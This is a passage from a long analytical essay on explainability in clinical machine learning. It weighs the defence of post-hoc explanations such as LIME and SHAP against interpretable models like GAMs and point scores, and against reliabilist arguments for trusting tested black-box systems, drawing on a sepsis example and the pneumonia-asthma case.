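Hatherley and colleagues think people expect too much of explanations because they treat the black-box problem as one problem with one solution, a view they call the "silver bullet" thesis. They distinguish several problems. Some are technical, such as describing the model as a whole or explaining why it gave a particular output. Others are ethical, and here they draw on the philosopher Maya Krishnan. A doctor who can't follow the model's reasoning may not be justified in accepting its output, may miss a bias in it, and may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

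These problems can have different solutions. If a test has been right for 90% of similar patients, that may justify accepting its result even though nobody can explain it. But that record doesn't help much when the doctor thinks the test is wrong about this patient, because she needs to know whether he is one of the other 10%. A list of the inputs that most influenced the result might help her, for example by drawing her attention to a mistyped respiratory rate.

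But Babic and colleagues claim that explanations fail to give understanding. That claim doesn't rely on the silver-bullet thesis, and evidence of other benefits doesn't rebut it. As evidence that explanations improve accuracy, Hatherley and colleagues cite Senoner and colleagues, who found that radiologists did better with saliency maps. The maps may have helped simply by making radiologists look twice at a patch of lung, which requires no understanding of the model. Better accuracy would be an excellent reason to show the maps, but it is a different benefit from understanding.

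The claim about justification has a similar gap. Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics to the sample sepsis patient and a colleague asks why. She can point to 63 breaths a minute and a systolic pressure of 77, which are good reasons whatever the software did with them. But both numbers were in the record before the software ran, so the explanation was a reminder. Hatherley and colleagues concede in a note that insincere justifications can't reliably guide action. They want hospitals to combine explanations with information about how the developer built and tested the system, which would then provide much of the justification.

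### Whether understanding has to rest on truths

Philosophers call knowledge "factive" because nobody can know something false. They disagree about whether understanding is factive too. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) takes the strict view that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Jonathan Kvanvig is more moderate and holds that a person's central beliefs about the subject must be true but some peripheral ones may be false.

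Catherine Elgin rejects both requirements. In *Understanding and The Facts*, Elgin (2007) calls the factive conception "unduly restrictive" because science is full of models that are strictly false. Such a model can be a felicitous falsehood, Elgin's (2004) term in *True Enough* for a falsehood that shares the important features of the facts and makes those features easier to see. In *True Enough* (2017), a blog post about her later book of the same name, she adds that scientists expect current models to be replaced by better ones, "but not by the unvarnished truth".

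*The truth about better understanding?* replies that a strictly factive theory can still account for idealizations. One option is to say that the false model helps someone grasp a truth, and that only the truth belongs to the understanding.

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, brought this debate to black-box models. He thinks it is impossible to give a true explanation of a black box's decision in the sense philosophers of science usually require. He proposes that researchers instead aim for understanding, which they can gain from representations that aren't entirely true. For example, a subway map shows the distances and the course of the tunnels inaccurately, but it is useful because it shows the lines, stations and intersections correctly.

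Páez also discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard that favors the strict side. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, but faulty wiring caused the fire. He clearly doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be absurd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

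Post-hoc explanations can resemble either case. The surrogate that listed creatinine when the black box used lactate is like the belief about vandals, because it names the wrong cause. Strevens would reject it as incorrect, and Kvanvig because the false part is central. Elgin could hardly call it true enough for a doctor deciding whether to discount the score, since it led her to overrule a correct warning. An attribution that names the right inputs but gets their sizes slightly wrong is more like the engineer's physics. Even a strict factivist can accept it if the doctor believes only that these inputs raised the score by roughly these amounts, because that is true. The dispute about truth therefore matters less to a doctor than where the falsehood lies and whether she knows about it.

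### How a false law explains a gas

The standard example of a useful falsehood is the ideal gas law, which Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, describe as arguably the front line of the debate. It says that

$$PV = nRT$$

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its absolute temperature and R a constant. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that the molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas is like that. But the assumption shows why squeezing a gas raises its pressure. In half the volume, the same molecules hit each part of the wall twice as often, so at a constant temperature the pressure doubles. A student who grasps this can answer questions about changes she has never seen, such as what happens if the volume falls to a third.

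Physicists also know when the law stops working. The van der Waals equation corrects for both false assumptions:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

The constant a reflects how strongly the molecules attract one another, and b reflects how much space they take up. With textbook values for carbon dioxide, one mole at 300 kelvin in a 25-liter container has a pressure of 0.998 bar by the ideal law and 0.994 bar by van der Waals, a difference of less than half a percent. In a half-liter container, the ideal law gives 50 bar and van der Waals about 40. The molecules are so close that their interactions matter, and the ideal law is no longer accurate enough for most purposes.

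### LIME as an idealization

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that surrogates work like the gas law. He restates the critics' argument in a form he thinks is easier to defend, which is that an explanation model probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding because it computes a different function from the black box and matches its outputs imperfectly. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because the gas law also misdescribes its target and makes imperfect predictions, and it still provides understanding.

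He argues that someone understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. He offers this as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, and holds that understanding comes in degrees. If a climate scientist explains the role of rising temperatures and drought in wildfires to a layperson, the layperson gains some understanding of wildfires, though less than the scientist has.

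A false model can also simply be bad. Fleisher describes three benefits of idealizations and treats them as evidence, though not proof, that a successful model's falsehoods are deliberate and useful. One is simplification, which makes the model easy enough to follow. Another is "flagging", where the modeler gives something an obviously false value, such as zero, to show readers that it makes no difference. The gas law does this with molecular interactions, and LIME does something similar when it grays out the parts of a picture that barely affected the label.

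An idealization can also leave out things that do make a difference, so that people can focus on one pattern. Fleisher's example is vampire bats, which have to feed every night and will regurgitate blood for a bat that failed to. Biologists explain this with a model of repeated exchanges between two bats, in a population that is infinitely large and reproduces asexually. Those assumptions are far from true, but they make it easier to see how sharing can benefit a bat in the long run when others reciprocate. LIME leaves out the effects of large changes to the input so that people can focus on the effects of small ones. Fleisher thinks this suits a rejected loan applicant, because learning the effect of a small rise in income would help her more than learning the effect of an enormous change in her debts.

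This last reason for using LIME is weaker in acute medicine, because a septic patient's condition can change a lot in a few hours. Treatment might raise systolic pressure from 77 to 110, which may be well outside the region where the surrogate is accurate. An explanation of the effect of a two-point rise would not help the doctor much.

Fleisher also considers how anyone could know that a surrogate accurately represents a model that nobody understands. He answers that scientists are in the same position with bats and subatomic particles, and judge their models by how well they predict. His answer is too modest in one respect, because a developer can test a surrogate in a way that a biologist, who can't rerun evolution, cannot test a theory. The developer can run the black box on a million invented patients overnight and measure exactly where the surrogate's outputs differ from the model's.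 A manufacturer that hasn't done this can't use the comparison with science as an excuse.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) extends the analogy to interpretable models. These simplify the real world, it argues, so accepting one is like accepting a surrogate that simplifies a black box. But when an interpretable model oversimplifies the disease, its predictions get worse, and anyone can detect this by testing it on patients with known diagnoses. A surrogate doesn't make the predictions, so it can be badly wrong about the black box without affecting their accuracy, and somebody has to test it separately.

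Fleisher admits that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most, and that successful uses "may (or may not) be relatively rare at the moment". He concludes only that a surrogate doesn't, in principle, have to give ersatz understanding. That refutes the strongest version of the critics' argument, but a clinician looking at a particular explanation still doesn't know whether it is a good one.

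### What the user knows about the distortion

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that Fleisher shows what these methods aim at, but not that they succeed. She compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the modelers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but that nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later dropped. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, so that can't be the difference between them.

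Sullivan adopts Strevens's theory of idealization, under which a modeler may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law meets this condition at low pressure. Physicists can show this by adding ever more accurate terms for the interactions between molecules and finding that their contributions shrink to almost nothing. The Dutch modelers, however, distorted how far the nitrogen from roads travels, which does make a difference to who is found to cause the pollution.

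LIME and SHAP also leave out interactions, in their case between findings. Among the three invented models with identical attributions, this omission is harmless for model B, which is additive, but not for model A, where the interaction determines the effect of correcting the blood pressure. The simplification is therefore a good idealization of model B but a bad one of model A, and the attributions do not show the difference.

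Sullivan adds that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users generally know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. Páez makes a similar demand, quoting Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, who say that users of an approximation must know where it is reliable and where it breaks down, or it may mislead them. A clinician usually has no comparable training in attribution methods. She can probably guess that a short list leaves things out, as Fleisher's account of flagging requires. But nothing about "lactate 0.3, blood pressure 0.3" is flagrantly false, so she has no cue that adding up the numbers is itself a simplification.

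Sullivan suggests ways to test an explanation as an idealization. The most demanding rule requires the explanation model to give the same output as the black box for every input. Under a more local rule, which she calls "elimination", removing the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant must leave the decision unchanged. On the sepsis screen, for example, somebody could replace every value that the screen doesn't list with a typical one and check that the patient stays in the highest risk category. In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested LIME or SHAP in this way. Such an experiment would be worth doing, although it wouldn't expose the problem in the three invented models, because both findings are on the list there and there is nothing to eliminate.

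Counterfactual explanations also involve some idealization, in Sullivan's view, because selecting one counterfactual from many implies that the chosen change is the one that matters.

### Predicting the output without knowing the process

Functional understanding may seem easier to achieve. A doctor doesn't need to know how a model combines the results of a thousand decision trees if she can predict its output. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. They say that doctors with this ability have some causal understanding of the system, so they can better judge how much weight to give its output.

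Whether a doctor has functional understanding depends on what she wants to predict. From the attributions that the three invented models share, she could correctly predict the risk with both findings normal. She couldn't predict the risk with only the blood pressure corrected, because the models give different risks for that change. By the defenders' own standard, she doesn't functionally understand the model for that second change, although she may feel equally confident about both predictions. The defence still holds, but only for questions that a list of attributions can answer.

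Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez in support of representations that aren't truthful, but Páez thinks that purely functional understanding isn't enough. He says that settling for it means trusting the black box "as one trusts a reliable oracle". In his view, trying out different inputs gives only weak generalizations, and a record of past accuracy can't show who is to blame for an unexpected, harmful output. He wants people to have at least a local grasp of how the parts of the model depend on one another, and he thinks a good approximation can provide it.

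Páez worries most that a model's past patterns may not hold in new data. Suppose ambulance crews begin to give fluids on the way to the hospital, so that patients arrive with higher blood pressure but are just as ill. A doctor might predict every score correctly and not notice that the scores have become too low. This is a good objection to relying on prediction alone, but with a reliable attribution she would at least know that the model depends heavily on blood pressure, which she needs to know to suspect a problem when the crews change their practice. Functional understanding that includes knowing which inputs matter is therefore more useful than Páez allows, though Hatherley and colleagues overstate its usefulness when it comes from a list that the doctor can't test.

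### Whether people ask more of software than of doctors

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics apply a double standard when they require a post-hoc explanation to replicate the process that produced an output, since they don't require this of a doctor's explanation. A senior doctor who suspects sepsis may say that the patient's breathing worried her, even though she reacted to a general impression that she can't describe and found the reason afterward. Her colleagues act on such explanations all the time.

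The argument goes back to a 2019 paper by John Zerilli and colleagues, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. *Position*, a workshop version of *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, similarly observes that human experts rationalize after the fact and still perform reliably.

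This is a strong reply to the claim that an explanation must reproduce the actual process to be acceptable, because medicine could not function under that rule. But it doesn't show that an attribution is as good as a colleague's explanation. Doctors trust a colleague partly for the reason she gives and partly because they know her training and have seen how her earlier judgments turned out. The strength of the comparison with human practice also depends on what the explanation is for. Zerilli (2022), in a later paper, considers only explanations meant to justify an automated decision. The comparison is most persuasive there, since people often accept a good reason without asking what went on in someone's head. It is less persuasive for a doctor who wants to find out whether a score rests on a faulty reading.

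Doctors can also question a colleague. If they ask whether she would still suspect sepsis with a normal blood pressure, she can answer, and may realize in answering that her first explanation was wrong. Doctors can't question a static list of attributions this way. If software lets them change an input and run the model again, they can get a better answer than the colleague's, because she can only guess what she would have thought. The comparison therefore supports interactive software more than it supports attributions.

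A colleague can also be held to her explanation. If she says that a high lactate decided the matter and then ignores an equally high one the following week, others can point out the inconsistency, and she may change how she practices. When software prints a list of reasons, the black box will compute the next score in the same way whatever the list contains. A colleague can also lose her reputation or her license for careless reasoning, whereas with software the responsibility falls on the doctor who acted on the score and the company that sold the software.

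The company's interests matter most after something has gone wrong. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a complicated black box has no single true reason for an output, so the ambiguity between explanations "cannot be resolved in principle". If so, critics who demand the actual reason may be asking for something that doesn't exist, but whoever chooses the explanation can pick a convenient one. The paper limits its criticism to settings where the parties have opposing interests. A manufacturer and a doctor mostly want the same thing during a patient's treatment, but may not once the patient's family has sued.

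Finally, people tolerate bad explanations from one another, but that isn't a reason to produce more of them. To support their claim that human explanations also mislead, Hatherley and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which people often let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier when the stranger gave an empty reason, such as having to make copies. If doctors respond to software the same way, that supports the critics' fear that an explanation can satisfy people without informing them. To reduce the risk, Hatherley and colleagues suggest measures such as having doctors record their own judgment, or wait thirty seconds, before they see the output.

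### When the defence holds

The defence holds for a particular explanation only if somebody has measured its fidelity in the region around the patient. Agreement at the patient's own values isn't enough, since the attributions for all three invented models agree there. If the screen also showed that a linear fit explains only two-thirds of the variation in the black box's outputs, as in models A and C, a doctor would have a reason not to treat the 0.3 as the effect of correcting the blood pressure.

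The explanation also needs a stated range in which it is accurate, just as the gas law works within a range of pressures. Suppose the manufacturer of the sepsis software had found that the attributions predict the score to within five points when the respiratory rate changes by no more than ten breaths a minute. A doctor who suspects that someone typed 63 instead of 36 would know that a change of 27 is outside that range, so she has to correct the entry and run the software again.

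The list would still have been useful to her, because it showed which of up to 22 entries to check first. An attribution can help with that if it identifies the right inputs, even when the sizes are rough. But even a completely faithful attribution can't establish whether the patient has sepsis or whether fluids will help him. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* accordingly treats medical explanations as practical but not exhaustive, and combines them with thorough validation of the software in real clinical settings. Sullivan also wants developers to test whether the people who receive an explanation recognize its limits, because a stated range doesn't protect a patient if the doctor hasn't noticed it.

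## The case for models that need no separate explanation

A doctor needs to know an explanation's fidelity and range only because one function makes the prediction and another explains it. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argues that developers should remove the second function by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, so that the explanation a doctor reads is the calculation that produced the prediction.

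Rudin suggests two possible rules for governments. Under the stricter one, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Under the weaker one, an organization introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that buyers could see what the complexity adds. Rudin expects companies to resist, because they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not for a formula that anyone can copy. She proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She admits that the strict rule could discourage companies from taking part if governments applied it too broadly.

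Part of her case has nothing to do with surrogates. Doctors often know things that the software doesn't, for example that a patient stopped taking his blood pressure tablets last week. If they can see how the score uses blood pressure, they can judge how far to adjust it. With a black box they have to guess. Short formulas also leave less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain an error. At the same rate, about 20% of patients would have an error in a test with 22 inputs, like the sepsis software, and 5% in a test with five. (This is really an argument for short models, which are usually also readable.)

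### How to read one patient's prediction

Doctors already use hundreds of point scores, which give each finding a whole number of points and use a table to convert the total into a risk. In Rudin's example, from criminal justice, a 22-year-old with two earlier arrests gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and a total of 2 means a 73.1% risk of another arrest within three years of release. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the points by searching the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the combination that best fits past outcomes, with a penalty for each finding used. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a medical score by hand before RiskSLIM helped him, and the work led to a screening scale for adult ADHD.

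A generalized additive model, or GAM, is more flexible, because it learns a whole curve for each input instead of a fixed number of points. For a yes-or-no outcome it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

where p is the predicted risk, β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve that anyone can plot. The left-hand side is the log odds, which is 0 when the risk is 50%.

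Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to pneumonia patients, about one in ten of whom died. A risk of 10% corresponds to a baseline of −2.20. Their curve for age adds 0.35 at 86 and subtracts 0.27 below 50, and a fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more. For an invented patient of 86 with such a fever, whose other findings contribute nothing, the sum looks like this:

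| Term | Contribution | Running total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |

The contributions add up in log odds, not percentage points, so the same fever raises a 45-year-old's risk by 11 points, from 8% to 19%, but the older patient's by 16.

This table looks much like a SHAP display, but a doctor can also use it to work out what the model would output if an input changed. If the thermometer was faulty and a normal temperature contributes nothing, she can remove the 1.00 and know that the model would output 14%. She couldn't do this with the list that the three invented models shared. When two inputs interact, developers can add a term for the pair and plot it as a heat map, which turns a GAM into a GA²M. If a GA²M had learned invented model A, the curves and the map would show that the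 risk rises only when lactate is high and blood pressure is low.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. The researchers also trained a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma.

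In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Caruana (2017) adds that they tend to seek care sooner. Without intensive care, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might therefore have sent them home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

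The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that patients with asthma were safe, because those patients had received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers knew how to fix this, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also been treated aggressively and would also have appeared safe. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

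Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on 9,847 of the project's patients. The asthma pattern reappeared. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that had not appeared in the earlier rules. An expert can repair such a model by setting a term to zero or redrawing its curve.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the asthma rule made predictions for them more accurate. Correcting the rule could lower the model's measured accuracy. According to Caruana (2022), the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which needs to know how patients fare under existing care, but it needs correcting before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

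A defender of post-hoc explanations could reply that running SHAP on the neural network for many patients would probably have revealed the asthma pattern too. Rudin concedes something similar about a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, writing that even an explanation method would have revealed the problem. But to remove the asthma pattern, the developers of a neural network would have to retrain it and then check whether it had relearned the pattern from chronic lung disease or some other related finding. A retrained additive model might relearn the pattern too, but its new curves would show it.

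### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She says that when the inputs are structured and meaningful, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well once the data are carefully prepared. Interpretability can even improve accuracy, because it helps developers notice and correct errors in the data. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and cleaning the data helped much more.

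The clinical figures in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* support her. They give the area under the curve for deaths from pneumonia in 4,352 test patients, and for readmission within 30 days in 100,823:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
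| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA²M comes first on pneumonia and is 0.0002 behind the best model on readmission. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but the networks tested in the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA²M. These results are more than a decade old, so they can't show how much accuracy a hospital would give up today.

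The readmission model has 4,456 terms, so its readability is also debatable. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions raise his log odds by about 1.5, but his total is about 5 above the baseline. Thousands of smaller terms account for more than two-thirds of the increase. The six numbers are exact, but a doctor who reads only those doesn't know most of the reasons for the prediction.

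The sepsis software's random forest clearly outperformed SOFA, but that comparison does not show that a black box was needed, because SOFA is not a readable model fitted to the same 22 inputs to predict sepsis. A GAM trained on the manufacturer's own data would be a fairer comparison. The gap might then shrink to almost nothing or stay large, and Rudin's weaker rule would require the manufacturer to publish the result.

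### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that simple, accurate models often exist. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

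$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here L is a model's error on the training data, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra error one will accept.

The argument assumes that the outcome is noisy. A pneumonia patient's survival depends partly on factors that nobody recorded, and making a model more complex doesn't let it predict their effects. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that such noise produces many good models. The argument also assumes that every complex model has a simple counterpart whose predictions differ from its own by no more than a small distance δ. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes packing the Rashomon set with non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball contains at least one simple model, so a set with room for four balls contains at least four simple models that are also accurate.

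*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) points out that it can be useful to prove a good simple model exists before searching for one, because the search can be computationally very hard. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a quicker test, which is to run several different algorithms on the data. Similar results suggest a large Rashomon set. In the pneumonia table, all five scores are within 0.015 of one another. On the project's other pneumonia dataset, however, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77, so the test gives less reason to expect a good simple model there.

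Babic and colleagues also favor interpretable models, but they make an exception for images and genetic data, which fits this theory. They suggest that many authorized medical devices use black boxes because people consider them better at tasks with enormous numbers of inputs. A short formula that uses individual pixels can't recognize a tumor nearly as well as a neural network can, so the second assumption fails for images, even when the diagnosis is noisy. Genetic data are harder to judge. Each variant has a name, but if thousands of them matter in combination, no short formula will approximate the best model.

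A large Rashomon set also limits what a doctor can learn from a readable model. Rudin acknowledges that models in the set can make different predictions despite being almost equally accurate, and sees this as giving experts more freedom to choose one they find sensible. But two hospitals might then choose different point scores, and one score might rate a patient as high risk because of her lactate while the other rates her as low risk. The doctors could see how each score was calculated, but they couldn't tell from this which rating was right.

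### Image models with readable parts

For images, Rudin proposes building a readable step into the neural network. A prototype network learns typical patches from its training images, such as the head of a particular species of bird. It compares parts of a new image with these patches and classifies the image by a weighted sum of the similarities. The patches and weights it displays are therefore part of the actual calculation. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from.

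Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, examines an interpretable network for reading mammograms by Barnett and colleagues. They had radiologists mark the edges of suspicious masses and penalized the network for using other parts of the image. Radiologists had an area under the curve of 0.91, and the network was about seven points lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how the network compares with an unconstrained one, and therefore how much accuracy, if any, it loses by being interpretable. Nobody had shown that it reduces diagnostic errors either.

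He also doubts that there is a sharp line between built-in and post-hoc explanations, and asks whether it matters if developers build a map of the important regions into a network's last layers or add it on top. This can matter for faithfulness, because a built-in step affects the output and an added map doesn't. But the readable step comes after many layers that nobody can read. When the network treats a patch as similar to a malignant prototype, the radiologist learns more than she would from a saliency map, but she can't tell whether the network responded to the shape of the edge, the texture or the brightness.

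Concept-based models have a related problem. They estimate findings that doctors have names for, such as an irregular edge, and then use a simple formula to combine the estimates. A radiologist can check whether the edge is irregular, which is a real advantage. But the model's estimate for "irregular edge" may also reflect other features of the image that helped it fit the diagnoses, so the name may not describe everything the formula uses.

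### Whether readability is worth some accuracy

Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, the use of simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from a moderate kind that combines deep learning with readable parts. He doubts that the strong kind can replace the best networks in tasks where they perform exceptionally well. He defends the moderate kind only conditionally, because new black-box models could always outperform it by a wider margin. If interpretability and performance do conflict, he prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that works stably across hospitals to one that excels in some conditions and fails badly in others. He adds that many impressive scores partly reflect overfitting to a particular benchmark.

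However, developers have to demonstrate this stability. The readable pneumonia model had also learned a pattern that would have failed once admission policy changed. Its readability helped people find the pattern but did not prevent the model from learning it.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, go further and argue that an interpretable model can be better for patients even if it is less accurate. (Hatherley later co-wrote the defense of post-hoc explanations.) The philosopher Alex John London had called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". They reply that patients benefit only if doctors use the output well, and cite research in which people avoided accurate algorithms they found opaque. Suppose a black box detects 90 of 100 septic patients and an interpretable model detects 85. If doctors act on 70% of the black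 box's correct warnings and 80% of the interpretable model's, they treat 63 patients with the black box and 68 with the interpretable model.

This shows that a less accurate model could do more good, but the result depends on the invented percentages. If doctors acted on 75% of the black box's warnings, the two models would do about equally well, and at 80% the black box would do more good. Doctors might also act on more of the readable model's false alarms. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard claim only that interpretability is sometimes worth some loss of accuracy, and they accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits.

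They also argue that a widespread preference for readable models, even if it is mere prejudice, gives developers a reason to build them, because doctors may not use anything else. This argument proves too much, because it would also give developers a reason to attach a reassuring but unfaithful explanation to a black box if doctors would not adopt it otherwise.

### Mistaking a coefficient for a cause

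Caruana and colleagues warn that people will want to interpret a readable model's curves causally, although the curves show only correlations and can change when developers add or remove an input. In the pneumonia model, patients without a blood urea nitrogen measurement had a lower risk. Doctors probably hadn't ordered the test because these patients looked healthy, and nobody would conclude that skipping the test saves lives. Other terms are easier to misread, such as the jump in risk at about age 67, which may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance rather than a biological change.

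With either SHAP or a readable model, a doctor may assume without good reason that treating a finding will lower the patient's risk. The readable model gives firmer grounds only for believing that the finding changed the score by a certain amount.

### The clinical tasks it can cover

The case for models that need no separate explanation is most convincing when they predict from a moderate number of meaningful measurements, as with the risk of dying from pneumonia and probably the risk of sepsis. It is also attractive when treatment has shaped the data, as it had for the asthma patients, because an expert may spot a dangerous pattern that improves a model's score on accuracy tests. When a model has thousands of inputs, as the readmission model does, specialists can still inspect and repair individual terms, but a doctor at the bedside gets only a partial explanation.

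Interpretable models can use some information from images. The pneumonia model included chest X-ray findings, such as fluid around the lung and a collapsed lobe, as separate inputs alongside the laboratory results. These models are therefore limited less by the source of the information than by whether someone can first reduce it to a short list of findings without losing what matters. When a network finds useful signals in a raw image but no one can name them, a prototype layer makes only the network's last step readable. A hospital that wants the network's accuracy then needs some other reason to rely on it.

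## The case for trusting tested performance and asking for justification

Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody fully understands. Paracetamol has relieved pain for decades, but researchers are still working out how. Lithium steadies many patients' moods for reasons that remain uncertain. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors can rely on a black box in the same way, provided somebody has tested it carefully. On this view, a hospital that wants to use a neural network for its accuracy would need evidence of how often the network is right, not a description of how it works.

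Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on this question and found no consensus. They name London as the leading advocate of putting accuracy first. He starts from how little medicine knows about causes. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know the relevant forces very well, but doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment helps, and theories that claimed to explain these things have done harm. For example, surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could because a theory implied that this would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that a careful test of whether something works often deserves more confidence than an explanation of why it should.

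London responds to the asthma example by arguing that the network was right about deaths under standard care and would mislead a hospital only about who needs that care. He therefore wants regulators to limit each system to the decisions it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. This is a good rule, but someone has to notice the difference between predicting deaths under standard care and deciding who needs it. In the pneumonia project, people noticed because one of the models was readable.

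### What counts as evidence of reliability

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory, computational reliabilism, of when a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output. Reliabilists think a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe that process. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, for example, but they can still be justified in believing what they see. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. On this theory, the staff can be justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI usually gets doses right.

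The next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable one whose first results were right by luck. This comparison doesn't set a minimum for how often a system must be right. A system that was right 60% of the time would be right "most of the time", but nobody should give chemotherapy on that basis. The hospital still has to set that minimum, which depends on what a mistake would do to the patient.

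Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation, in which developers compare the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how somebody built it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
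- The judgment of experts, which they consider especially important in medicine.

Reliabilists doubt that transparency can replace evidence from testing. If a developer offers a second algorithm to show how the first one works, a doctor needs a reason to believe the second, whose workings she can't follow either. A third algorithm would raise the same problem. This is a strong objection to surrogate models, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second algorithm. It is also weaker than it seems, because if outside tests can justify trust in a black box, they can justify trust in an explanation method too. Once a developer had shown that a method's attributions correctly predict how the model responds to changed inputs, a reliabilist would have little reason to reject them.

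Durán and Jongsma count transparency as a further sign of reliability, and in one place they call it necessary. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that this is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency. Durán and Jongsma (2021) repeat in *Response to our reviewers* that their theory is a genuine alternative to transparency. They add that their list of signs is open-ended and could include a measure of an output's uncertainty.

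The theory also covers only whether to believe a prediction, not how to act on it. A system might reliably predict that a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say that they put safety first. Neither higher accuracy nor an explanation of the model would settle which group is right.

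### Why the comparison with drugs requires clinical trials

In the *Science* article, Babic, Gerke and colleagues compare medical AI to a "credence good", by which they mean something people use because they trust someone else's judgment of it. Many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. But they know that the FDA approved these drugs and that other experts keep examining them, and that is reason enough to prescribe them.

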